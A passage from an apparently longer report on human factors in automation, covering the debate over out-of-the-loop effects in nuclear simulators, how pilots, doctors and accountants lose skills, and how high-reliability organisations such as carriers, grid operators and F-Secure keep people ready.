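*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning's slides for a 2018 talk, adds two other simulator studies. In the first, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting performance during failures, although most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and nobody had to use the procedure system. In the second, from 2009, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when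 operators seemed to be out of the loop and had experts examine 17 probable cases. They concluded that performance had not declined as expected. However, the study was exploratory, and the slides don't describe a less automated condition for comparison.

### Was it a proper test?

Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in the same journal. Their main objection, discussed earlier under the definition of automation failure, was that the valve belonged to the plant and the procedure system itself never failed. This could also explain the result, since they thought it plausible that an aid that keeps working would help a crew manage a fault in the plant, and that a more capable aid would help more.

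Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, rejected most of Jamieson and Skraaning's case in a 2024 commentary but agreed with them on this point. She considered the stuck valve representative of many real automation failures. Skraaning and Jamieson had also explained that the procedure system could not move on to its next step while the valve was open. The automation therefore stopped in a way the crew could see. Their result is relevant to software that halts when conditions no longer suit it, but it does not show what crews would have done if the system had given them a wrong step, one of the failures Wickens and colleagues had wanted to see.

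They also objected that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether better routine performance came with worse performance during a failure. This is correct but matters less, because the prediction that failures get harder to handle can be tested without knowing how much the automation helped before it failed.

The measure of situation awareness is a more serious weakness. After each scenario, operators rated how important process parameters had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues argued that an operator can know that a valve's state matters without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. Endsley added that people who answer at the end may have worked out what was happening only after it was too late to help. In their 2024 rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson replied that stopping a realistic scenario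 to ask questions disrupts the work, and that the fault lasted the whole scenario, so operators had to keep it in mind. They described the questionnaire as a practical successor to an eye-tracking method whose scores had correlated with an established test in two studies. Those correlations support the eye-tracking method but don't show that the questionnaire measures the same thing. The reported rise in situation awareness is therefore doubtful and is weak evidence against the lumberjack effect.

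With only eight crews, the experiment could also have missed a real difference in performance. Jamieson and Skraaning responded to this objection in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and stood by their sceptical conclusions. They accepted that statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size, might have been low, and repeated the analysis with equivalent data from two more scenarios. According to their later rejoinder, this raised the power to .94, and the differences in response time and task performance were still far from significant (p = .78 and .70). This is a good answer to the objection that there was too little data, at least for effects of the size they assumed. Shayne Loft, another commentator, suggested using Bayesian statistics because they can measure how strongly the data favour no effect, whereas a non-significant result only fails to show one.

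The operators' own ratings are harder to dismiss. As automation increased, they reported more of the difficulties of being out of the loop and poorer cooperation with the system, and both trends were statistically significant. Wickens and colleagues complained that Jamieson and Skraaning had discounted these ratings, even though the questions were the most relevant to what the study set out to test. Loft agreed that the ratings should count, because experienced operators can often tell that they would struggle if demands rose. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the operators may simply have been unfamiliar with the system or disliked it.

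Both readings fit the data. The crews' workload ratings did not rise, which counts against the idea that they felt the problem and worked harder to make up for it. The ratings may still reflect a loss of margin that these scenarios were not hard enough to expose. Testing that would require harder scenarios with the same kind of crew.

Every scenario had a stuck valve, so Endsley also objected that crews were unlikely to be surprised after the first one. Skraaning and Jamieson replied in their rejoinder that the solution was still far from obvious, since crews varied in whether they found it, when they applied it and how quickly. This variation shows that not every crew had learned the solution, but it doesn't show that the failures still surprised them. In ordinary work, an operator may go months without a failure. Loft noted that people often miss the first failure of an automated system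 and do better on later ones, and that few experiments examine the response to a single failure. Endsley further argued that following a checklist with no competing task is unlikely to put people out of the loop. Skraaning and Jamieson flatly rejected that description, because their crews were monitoring the plant and dealing with several problems at once.

She argued more broadly that accidents already show the effect among professionals. She cited a list of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, and classed 58% of them as involving people who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. These cases show that experienced pilots can lose track of what automation is doing. But the list leaves out flights on which pilots with the same equipment coped, and gives no comparison with less automated aircraft, so it can't establish that a higher degree of automation makes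 this more likely.

### How much is settled?

A study at Idaho National Laboratory makes it less likely that the nuclear result depends on the kind of work rather than on the operators' expertise. *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) used a simplified simulation of a chemical plant with tanks to keep within set limits. It compared manual control with three forms of automation and introduced faults, including failures of the automation itself. More automation led to better performance in normal conditions, but to poorer situation awareness and performance under faults. The trade-off can therefore appear in process control, at least in a simplified version where the automation fails.

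Researchers had hoped that "adaptable" automation, in which operators choose which tasks to delegate and can take them back, would not make failures harder to handle. In one experiment, it performed better in normal conditions than an intermediate system in which the software proposed actions and the operator picked one, but it brought no advantage in situation awareness or in handling faults.

More recent work suggests that how well people handle a failure depends on how their aids combine, as well as on how much is automated. In simulated air traffic control, *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) studied people using a simple aid, which highlights aircraft that may be in conflict, alongside a more highly automated one. The combination could help when the more automated aid failed and the highlighting stayed reliable. When the highlighting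 failed too, people were worse at detecting the failure, apparently because they had relied on it to direct their attention. In a hub, a screen that flags suspicious trailer weights might protect against a bad loading plan, but not if the screen and the plan both use weights from the same drifting scale.

Real workplaces are also hard to place on the scale. In another study described in their slides, Jamieson and Skraaning tried to classify six realistic plant scenarios by their level of automation, using records of what each automatic device had done. Depending on how they combined the records, they could justify almost any classification. They also cite a US aviation report on airlines that defined fixed levels of automation for their pilots and later dropped them, because pilots switch functions on and off in combinations that can't be ranked from less to more automated. The 2014 meta-analysis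 avoided this problem because none of its 18 experiments compared systems that were more automated in one respect and less in another. A manager choosing between a hub with automatic forecasting and one with partly automated planning may face that comparison.

Neither side has changed its mind. Wickens (2021) was still presenting the lumberjack analogy in a NASA lecture, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, and in 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson still held that it had no reliable support in complex work. By then they were running new simulator studies of how nuclear operators respond to systemic failures, which could address the objection that the automation never really failed.

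It is well established that more automation improves routine performance in laboratory tasks. It probably also worsens performance in those tasks when the automation fails, though this effect varies between experiments and nobody can give a general figure for it. Whether the effect extends to experienced professionals is still an open question, as Wickens and colleagues themselves concluded. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that designers should not treat it as a law, but one series of simulator experiments can't justify their stronger claim that the model has little to offer designers of complex systems.

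Hub supervisors fall somewhere between the students and the reactor operators that researchers have tested. They know their building far better than a student knows a simulation, but few have anything like a reactor operator's training for faults. A manager would be wise to assume that handing the trailer plan to software will make a crash harder to handle. She can test this by switching the planner off for an hour on a quiet night and timing how long the supervisor takes to produce a workable plan, which will tell her more about her own hub than an average tau can. The test would not show whether the supervisor could spot a wrong plan while the planner was running, and neither the meta-analysis nor the nuclear experiment tested that directly.

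## What skills do people lose when automation does the work?

A supervisor who takes that test soon after the planning software arrives will probably do well, because she has planned trailers by hand for years. Three years later she may be slower, and a colleague hired in the meantime may never have drawn up a plan. Most of the experiments on degree of automation lasted only hours, so they can't show how skills fade over months or years.

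In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why losing skills matters wherever a person must still deal with emergencies. She was writing mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers tend to see operators as unreliable and automate as much of the work as possible. Operators keep the tasks that designers could not automate, and they have to monitor the system and take over when something goes wrong. They need practice to take over well, but the automation now does the routine work that used to provide it. They also need more skill than usual, because the process is already going wrong when they take over. Bainbridge concluded that automation leaves operators with a task that only someone already controlling the process could do.

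Better automation can make skill loss worse because it gives operators less practice. An operator whose system fails once every five years, rather than every week, gets almost none. Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

### Three kinds of loss

Manual skill is the ability to make the right movement at the right moment. Bainbridge describes experienced plant operators who bring a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while novices make it swing above and below the target. An expert who has only monitored the process for years may control it like a novice again. When it then responds oddly, she can't tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged her adjustment.

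Diagnosing a problem and planning what to do next are skills that depend on knowing how the process works. People need this knowledge when no procedure fits the situation. Bainbridge argued that people build it by using it and seeing the results, and that they retrieve it less easily when they seldom use it. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never have learned the work by hand.

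People also need situation awareness to take over, but it is different from all three. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has lost track of tonight's trailers could catch up in about that time, but she couldn't learn to plan a night's loading in half an hour.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument with few measurements of how fast these abilities fade. Later studies of pilots, doctors and accountants provide some, but none followed people from before automation to years afterwards.

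### Airline pilots in a simulator

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator at NASA. The pilots had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. A second pilot, working for the researchers, sat beside them and carried out tasks on request but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

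The pilots' manual skills had lasted fairly well. Only two of the sixteen said they practised at least sometimes with the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight director (a display showing which control inputs to make) all off. Yet when they flew by hand, they mostly kept to their assigned course, height and speed. The clearest exception was the missed approach, a busy manoeuvre in which the crew breaks off a landing and climbs away. During this manoeuvre, pilots strayed from 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other.

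The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new leg of the route. None of them had been practising this. All but one could still use the equipment to tune a radio beacon and fly to it, but the pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the published minimum height, and six flew the wrong heading after the missed approach. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant error.

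The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, having secretly disabled the system that would have announced them. This made each one a silent failure.

| Fault | Remarked on it | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned height |
| Skewed heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
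| False airspeed on every display | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

Unlike the participants who missed failures in the complacency experiments, nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but they then had difficulty dealing with it. When the airspeed reading was false, half of the pilots set off the stall warning no more than twice before they resolved the problem, but the other half set it off between four and thirteen times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar faults.

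The study did not test the same pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so it can't measure how much skill they lost. The false airspeed would also have been difficult for a pilot in perfect practice, since no working speed display remained. The researchers describe an older study that gives better evidence of decay. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained people to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The trainees' manual skills held up well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, tracking their position and recognising abnormal situations. The two studies found the same split between manual and cognitive skills by different methods, which makes the finding more credible than either study could alone.

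Pilots still supervise the automation, which could in principle keep their minds in practice. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of .56) and set off more stall warnings (.76). The researchers suspect that these pilots had fallen out of the habit of following the flight while the computer navigated. But the study tested sixteen pilots in a single session, so it is just as possible that some pilots are more prone to mind-wandering and have always navigated less well.

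### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In its 2012 final report, the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, found that ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, while the captain was resting and two co-pilots were flying. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without their normal protection against stalling.

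The failure was partial and, at first, limited. The crew lost reliable airspeed for about a minute at most. The engines and controls still worked, and the displays still showed whether the nose was up or down. Within seconds the co-pilots said they had lost the speed readings, but they did not begin the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft began to climb. His colleague noticed and told him to go back down, but the flying pilot's corrections were too small. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, losing speed until it stalled.

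The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling fast with its nose still high. None of the three identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

Lost skill is only part of the explanation. The BEA found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand or use the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. They had therefore never properly learned some of the skills they needed, rather than forgetting them through disuse. The BEA also considered surprise important. The sudden disconnection startled both men, and their teamwork broke down as they failed to make sense of what followed.

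The displays made this harder. No message stated plainly that the measured speeds disagreed. The flight director disappeared and came back several times, and at moments it showed a nose-up command. Worst of all, the stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the right action seemed to cause the alarm.

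The BEA did not assign a percentage to each cause of the accident, and nobody could do so reliably from a single flight. Poor manual handling started the climb, and surprise probably contributed. The failure to recognise the stall then made the accident fatal, and the confusing displays contributed greatly to that failure. The simulator study supports this account. Almost all of its pilots let the aircraft approach a stall when their airspeed was false, but 14 of the 16 lowered the nose at the first warning. They also knew they were in an experiment, an advantage the co-pilots over the Atlantic did not have.

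### Doctors who used AI to find polyps

Pilots' automation mostly follows rules that engineers wrote, but a study of colonoscopy looked at what happened to experts who worked with an AI system that recognises images. As the doctor moves a camera through the bowel, the system marks possible polyps on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

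Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the centres used the AI or left it off depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre, while doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had an average of more than 27 years' experience.

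Before they started using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

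The comparison was observational, with no control group of centres that continued without AI. The lack of a control group matters because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but in more than a third of cases they did not know why the patient had come.

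Budzyń and colleagues list other limitations. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, which would be expected if those starting rates had been high partly by chance. The records did not include how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, so the researchers could not check whether the doctors were hurrying. The doctors also knew when the AI was off.

Most puzzling, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was more than they found without it in the same months but less than before it arrived, though the difference from the earlier rate was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues infer that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the unaided group already depended on it. But AI raised detection by about eight percentage points on average in 20 randomised trials, so an aided rate below the old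 unaided one could equally mean that the patients had changed. A clinic that compared only its AI days with its other days would see an improvement and have no reason to investigate either possibility.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. The researchers suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without the AI. If so, the doctors may still have had the skill but used it less carefully, and they might recover much faster than someone who had forgotten how to do the work.

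Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, proposed the term "skill reallocation". A doctor with reliable AI might spend less effort scanning for polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They considered this shift harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The idea is reasonable, but the study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else. A journal editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, treated a different study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, by Okumura and colleagues, as reassuring.

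The Polish team replied to van de Sande and colleagues that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that clinical trials should now determine whether the effect is real. The study gives hospitals a good reason to track doctors' detection rates when they work without AI, but it does not establish that AI made these doctors worse.

### Accountants who lost their software

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes how accountants at a Finnish IT services company, given the pseudonym AccComp, lost their automation completely. They had used specialised software to manage fixed assets, such as machinery, whose cost a company writes off over several years. Finnish companies can write off different amounts in their accounts and their tax returns, and mismatches become hard to trace if they build up. The software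 calculated both amounts and filled in the tax forms.

In 2015 managers replaced the software and the main accounting system with a general package that left the accountants to do much of this work by hand. The old software had not failed, and for years nobody had needed to do the calculations without it. Its reliability had therefore helped to hide the accountants' loss of skill.

The accountants found that they no longer knew how to calculate and report some of the write-offs. The old software had also been allocating the differences between accounting and tax figures to the right assets, and the accountants had not known that anyone needed to do this. They therefore didn't ask for this function when they listed the features they wanted in the new system, and it was left out as a luxury. They realised what had happened only when figures in the balance sheet failed to match, after two years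 in which nobody had made the allocations.

One of them had never managed fixed assets before the software arrived, so she had no manual skill to lose. Bainbridge had predicted this problem for the generation after the former manual operators. Such people are also harder to retrain, because a refresher course assumes that they once knew the material.

To recover, the staff studied the regulations and reconstructed the old software's logic by copying its tax form into a spreadsheet and checking new calculations against the historical records the software still displayed. They worked through difficult cases together and wrote manuals. The company sent them to outside courses and, for the hardest cases, bought advice from the firm that had made the discontinued software. One accountant, who had mainly done general bookkeeping, now spent most of her time on fixed assets and disliked the change.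 Her manager was also frustrated by the decision but thought people would now be more likely to question a wrong figure.

The accountants' recovery depended on having months to relearn their work and being able to look things up in the old system. A supervisor whose planning system crashes during a night shift doesn't have months to relearn the work, and probably has no old system to consult. The evidence is also narrow, because only three of the people interviewed had used both systems, and they described their loss of skill in hindsight, without any test of what they could do before.

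The researchers returned to the case in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), which draws on 25 interviews and describes how skill loss may reinforce itself. As people rely more on software, they become complacent and put less effort into maintaining their knowledge. Their skills weaken, which makes them more dependent on the software. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that some skills become obsolete and that maintaining them would waste time, but they see a problem when people remain accountable for work they no longer understand. By that standard, a parcel hub can safely let its staff forget how to sort by postcode if it will never sort by hand again, but not if hand sorting is its fallback.

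A company could try to estimate the loss before it automates a job. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a scoring system for financial firms that includes the risk of losing tacit knowledge, the judgement that people develop through experience and can't fully write down. Each term runs from 0 to 1:

risk = 0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality

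Codifiability measures how much of the work can be written down, and the other two terms cover how hard the loss would be to reverse and how much the work matters. A job that scores 0.70 or more stays with a person. Their example of a senior role scores about 0.56, so this part of the test would allow it to be automated. But they also assume that the risk rises by 0.03 a year as AI takes over routine cases, which would bring the role to 0.71 after five years. The weights come from a consensus within Santander's AI lab and the yearly rise is an assumption, so the score is a prompt for discussion and not a forecast. A company would have to hold that discussion before automating, because some years later, as at AccComp, nobody may remember everything the software does.

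## How do high-reliability organisations keep people ready, and does it work?

High-reliability organisations face the same loss of practice as the accountants at AccComp, with more at stake. They mostly deal with it by paying for extra staff and training that may look inefficient, such as a second person who watches the first, or a spare crew that spends the week in a simulator.

Field researchers have described these habits in detail at a handful of sites. They have had much more trouble showing that the sites have so few accidents because of these habits rather than money, familiar technology or luck.

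### Aircraft carriers

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations at sea as the most extreme activity the research group studied, with the greatest tension between safety and efficiency. The work is too complex for anyone on or off the ship to know every task, so crews can't rely on one person to spot a mistake.

Several people watch each carrier landing from different places. A landing signal officer beside the deck judges the approach and can wave the pilot off. The air boss, in the tower, watches the whole deck. Below the deck, sailors set the arresting gear (the cables that stop the aircraft) for the aircraft's weight and confirm the setting aloud with others. Experienced crew members don't follow all the radio and telephone talk but react when something differs from the routine they expect.

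A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, and the researchers were surprised by how flexibly people worked within it. The most junior sailor on deck can suspend flight operations without asking anyone, and has a duty to do so if he sees a danger. His superiors may review his judgement later, but they don't punish him for an honest false alarm. The Navy also moves people to new posts every few years, so a large part of any crew is always learning from the rest. This turnover forces people to explain and re-examine procedures that a settled crew might follow without thinking.

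In 1993, Karl Weick and Karlene Roberts called the result "heedful interrelating", meaning that each person does her own job with the others' jobs in mind. A sailor chaining down a jet, for example, would think about where the next jet has to taxi.

Little of this concerned automation. In the 1980s, the crews tracked aircraft on deck by moving cut-out shapes around a tabletop model, which kept working when electronic displays failed. The best-known HRO study is therefore good evidence of how people check one another, but much weaker evidence of how they check software.

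### Air traffic control

Air traffic controllers already depended on computers when the Berkeley group arrived. Roberts recounts how the controllers of the 1930s followed flights with maps, blackboards and boat-shaped weights, until engineers combined radar with computers. By the 1980s, software labelled each aircraft on the radar screen, but controllers still kept a paper strip for every flight and wrote each new instruction on it. If the computer failed, they could use the strips to keep aircraft apart, though they could handle fewer aircraft. Writing on the strips also gave controllers practice in updating their own picture of the traffic while the computer updated its display.

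Each controller is responsible for a block of airspace called a sector, often with a colleague who handles flight data and coordinates with neighbouring sectors. In *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (1991), Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described how this arrangement changes with the pace of work. In quiet periods, supervisors oversee the controllers in the usual hierarchy. When traffic builds up, colleagues who are free, sometimes including a supervisor, gather behind the controller with the heaviest load and point out conflicts she may have missed. In an emergency, people switch to roles they have rehearsed. The usual hierarchy returns once the pressure drops.

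Controllers can also reduce the load before it overwhelms them. According to Paul Schulman (2021), a political scientist who belonged to the Berkeley group, a controller who says "I find myself in unstudied conditions" can get a sector closed, which delays traffic for the sake of safety.

### Nuclear plants

Reactor operators can also stop work. Automatic systems shut a reactor down when measurements cross set limits, but Schulman reports that operators have also shut reactors down because they were unsure of the plant's condition or had never operated in such circumstances. They are trying to avoid what he calls precursor conditions, which come before the errors that could lead to an accident. Some are physical, such as high pressure, a missing backup or the loss of a sensor. Others concern people, such as overloaded operators, a noisy control room and departments that have stopped trusting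 one another.

The practice addresses silent failures better than an instruction to be vigilant would. An operator who loses confidence in the readings can stop without first proving that an instrument is wrong. HROs accept that this causes some unnecessary shutdowns. They also check sensors often and compare their readings with other sources of the same information, which would have exposed the drifting scale at the parcel hub.

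People in a nuclear control room have overlapping duties. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the US regulator required plants to provide a shift technical adviser, an engineer who assesses the plant's condition while others work the controls. Crews also practise regularly in a full simulator on faults they may never see at work. A plant can free crews for this training only if it employs more of them than it needs to run the reactor.

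In a 1993 study of the Diablo Canyon plant, Schulman identified a less obvious use of staff time. The plant tolerated different views of how its equipment worked and what could go wrong, which he called conceptual slack. Engineers, operators and maintenance staff argued over procedures at length and kept revising them. After one such session at a nuclear plant, a maintenance manager told his supervisors how to present the change to their crews: "Don't let them think we've thought of everything". These discussions take up a lot of skilled people's time, and on most days nobody can point to a problem they prevented.

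### Electricity control rooms

Operators of an electricity grid can't stop when they are unsure, because supply has to match demand from second to second. In *High Reliability Management* (2008), Emery Roe and Schulman studied the control room of the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid. They found that operators worked differently depending on how unpredictably conditions were changing and how many options they had for balancing the grid.

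| Mode | Conditions | Options | How operators keep the grid running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just-in-case | Stable | Many | They rely on ample reserves |
| Just-in-time | Volatile | Many | They put together new combinations of generators and lines as conditions change |
| Just-for-now | Volatile | Few | They patch the most urgent problem, knowing that the patch may cause another |
| Just-this-way | Stable, after emergency orders | Few | They impose a single course, such as cutting off some customers to save the rest |

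On a hot afternoon, an operator might begin with plenty of spare generation. Demand then rises faster than forecast, and she starts buying and rerouting power. If a large plant fails, she may have few options left, and each one uses up a reserve she could need an hour later. Operators can work for long periods in the just-in-time mode, where their skill makes up for thin reserves, but they try to leave the just-for-now mode quickly. An order to cut demand stabilises the grid, but some people lose power.

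The modes show that a skilled operator can manage with less slack, but only while she still has options to combine. An organisation that cuts its reserves because its staff have always coped may be cutting the resources that let them cope.

Automatic controls continuously adjust some generators, while dispatchers order larger changes in generation, routes and voltage. Dispatchers depend on software to know when to act. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, failed silently while other displays stayed on. For more than an hour, the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Neighbouring grid operators rang to report trouble. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that servers had failed, but they didn't make sure the operators knew they had lost their alarms. Power lines kept disconnecting, and the blackout that followed cut power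 to about 50 million people.

Schulman argues that major infrastructure accidents seldom result from things nobody could have known. More often, someone had the relevant information, but the person who needed it didn't receive it or disregarded it. The Ohio case fits his argument closely, and also shows that a control room of the kind researchers praise can fail badly at something as basic as passing on a message.

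### Two automated weapon systems

The US Navy and US Army use similar automation, which allows a rough comparison between the two organisations. The Navy's Aegis system links a ship's radar, computers and missiles, and the Army's Patriot system does much the same job from the ground. Both can fire automatically or recommend targets for people to approve.

The Navy learned from its own disaster on 3 July 1988, when the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly. The system's records showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. The large screens didn't show whether an aircraft was gaining or losing height, so someone had to compare successive altitude readings on a small display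 during a battle.

The Navy then funded a research programme on decisions under stress, which worked on clearer displays and on training crews to review their own communication. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how Aegis crews later managed their automation. Before a deployment, they wrote and tested rules for how the system could respond to each type of target. They could vary the degree of automation by situation, and no missile could be launched until someone had turned a physical key.

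Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The system classified the Tornado as a missile aimed at the battery's radar, and the crew had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found that the crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms. The crew also lacked some of their communications equipment, so they couldn't easily check the target with others. In the F/A-18 case, according to Scharre, the system showed a false missile track. A commander ordered the launchers made ready, and one fired because they were set to fire automatically.

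The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That training taught overtrust, in the sense used earlier. The Aegis crews that Scharre observed instead saw themselves as responsible for the software and for setting it up to suit each situation.

Patriot and Aegis crews had different jobs, which weakens the comparison. Patriot crews had to be ready for ballistic missiles that leave only seconds to respond, and the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft. Aegis crews had seldom faced such conditions when Scharre wrote. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistakenly shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in the Red Sea; the jet's crew ejected and survived. Comparing the services helps show how people can organise themselves around the same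 kind of machine, but it can't prove that the Navy's methods prevent such mistakes.

### A company whose core work is automated

In all these cases people do much of the central work themselves, or at least approve it. *High Reliability in Digital Organizing* (Salovaara, Lyytinen and Penttinen, 2019) studies F-Secure, a Helsinki company where that would be impossible. The company's software protects computers from viruses and other malware. On a typical day its systems identify and act on more than a million threats, such as a visit to an unsafe website, which is too many for people to review one by one.

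The software on a customer's computer works from rules. It checks the reputation of an internet address, inspects data that arrives from it, and watches the computer's behaviour for anything suspicious. The rules can fail by letting malware through or by blocking something harmless. Either failure may go unnoticed, because the program can't detect when its rules don't fit the case. Salovaara and colleagues connect this to the "frame problem" in artificial intelligence, the difficulty of preparing a program for situations its rules don't cover. They argue that machine learning doesn't remove the difficulty, because a trained system is still limited by its data and goal.

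They describe F-Secure's operations as three layers. The core layer is automatic and contains the company's own detection engine and a second from a partner that collects its malware samples independently. This addresses a weakness of the two-person crews described earlier, whose members could both rely on the same aid. A second engine built from different samples is less likely to make the same mistake, though the study doesn't report how often the two disagreed or which was right.

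The next layer is mainly people who look for the core's errors and repair its rules. They read logs and customer reports and watch a live display of the most common detections. When something unexpectedly jumps to the top of the list, an analyst suspects either a massive infection or a rule that has started blocking harmless files. She can't tell which from the number alone, but she knows which detection to investigate. Staff at the company regarded a false alarm that affected 70 or 80 users as serious.

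Before a new rule takes effect, automated tests check it for slips and for conflicts with existing rules. Analysts can also release a rule in "soft" mode, which records what the rule would have blocked but blocks nothing. When time is short, they may write a rule that recognises only one malicious file. In one case, attackers were exploiting a flaw in Flash Player that Adobe had not yet fixed. A rule for the single known file gave F-Secure time to write a broader one, as long as the attackers didn't change the file first.

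In the third layer, analysts look for threats that nobody has reported yet. They follow blogs and social media, set up vulnerable servers to attract attacks, and exchange samples with competitors. Salovaara and colleagues consider this layer necessary because people who only repair known errors can become as narrow as the rules they repair.

If the first team at F-Secure can't solve a problem within an hour or two, it passes it to more specialised analysts and eventually to a research unit. This takes time pressure off the front line and gives hard cases a slower, more careful examination, whereas many firms escalate problems to get a faster decision. In the worst cases, people from any team drop their other work to help, much as controllers gather behind a busy colleague.

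This arrangement may avoid part of the complacency problem, because the analysts have active work to do rather than waiting for a reliable machine to fail. They always find errors, since malware authors keep inventing new tricks. But the researchers didn't measure the analysts' attention, and a company where new problems appear less often might struggle to reproduce the effect.

When experts in the study solve a problem, they write the solution into the rules so that the problem shouldn't recur. An analyst who was asked how the front-line team learns from such cases said that it doesn't and has no need to. This is efficient as long as the rules work, but it could eventually leave the team short of skills, like the accountants at AccComp.

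Fast correction is also risky, because a bad rule can spread as quickly as a good one. In July 2024 another security company, CrowdStrike, released a faulty update that had passed its automated checks, and the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Checks before release can miss errors, which is a good reason to release updates to a few machines first.

The evidence that F-Secure is highly reliable comes mostly from outside the study. The testing firm AV-Test rated its protection the best on the market for five years in the 2010s. Salovaara and colleagues held 15 interviews with people managers had identified as the most knowledgeable, and watched two analysts for half a day each. They didn't study a less successful competitor, which might have had the same three layers.

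In an earlier paper on F-Secure, *Flexibility vs. Structure* (2015), Salovaara, Lyytinen and Penttinen found four of the five HRO principles but no sensitivity to operations, because software had taken over the real-time work. In 2019, with more interviews and some observation, they found all five, counting log monitoring and customers' reports as sensitivity to operations. They may have learned more by then. But if the same monitoring can be counted either way, the principles are too loose to test whether a company is an HRO.

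### Do the practices explain the safety?

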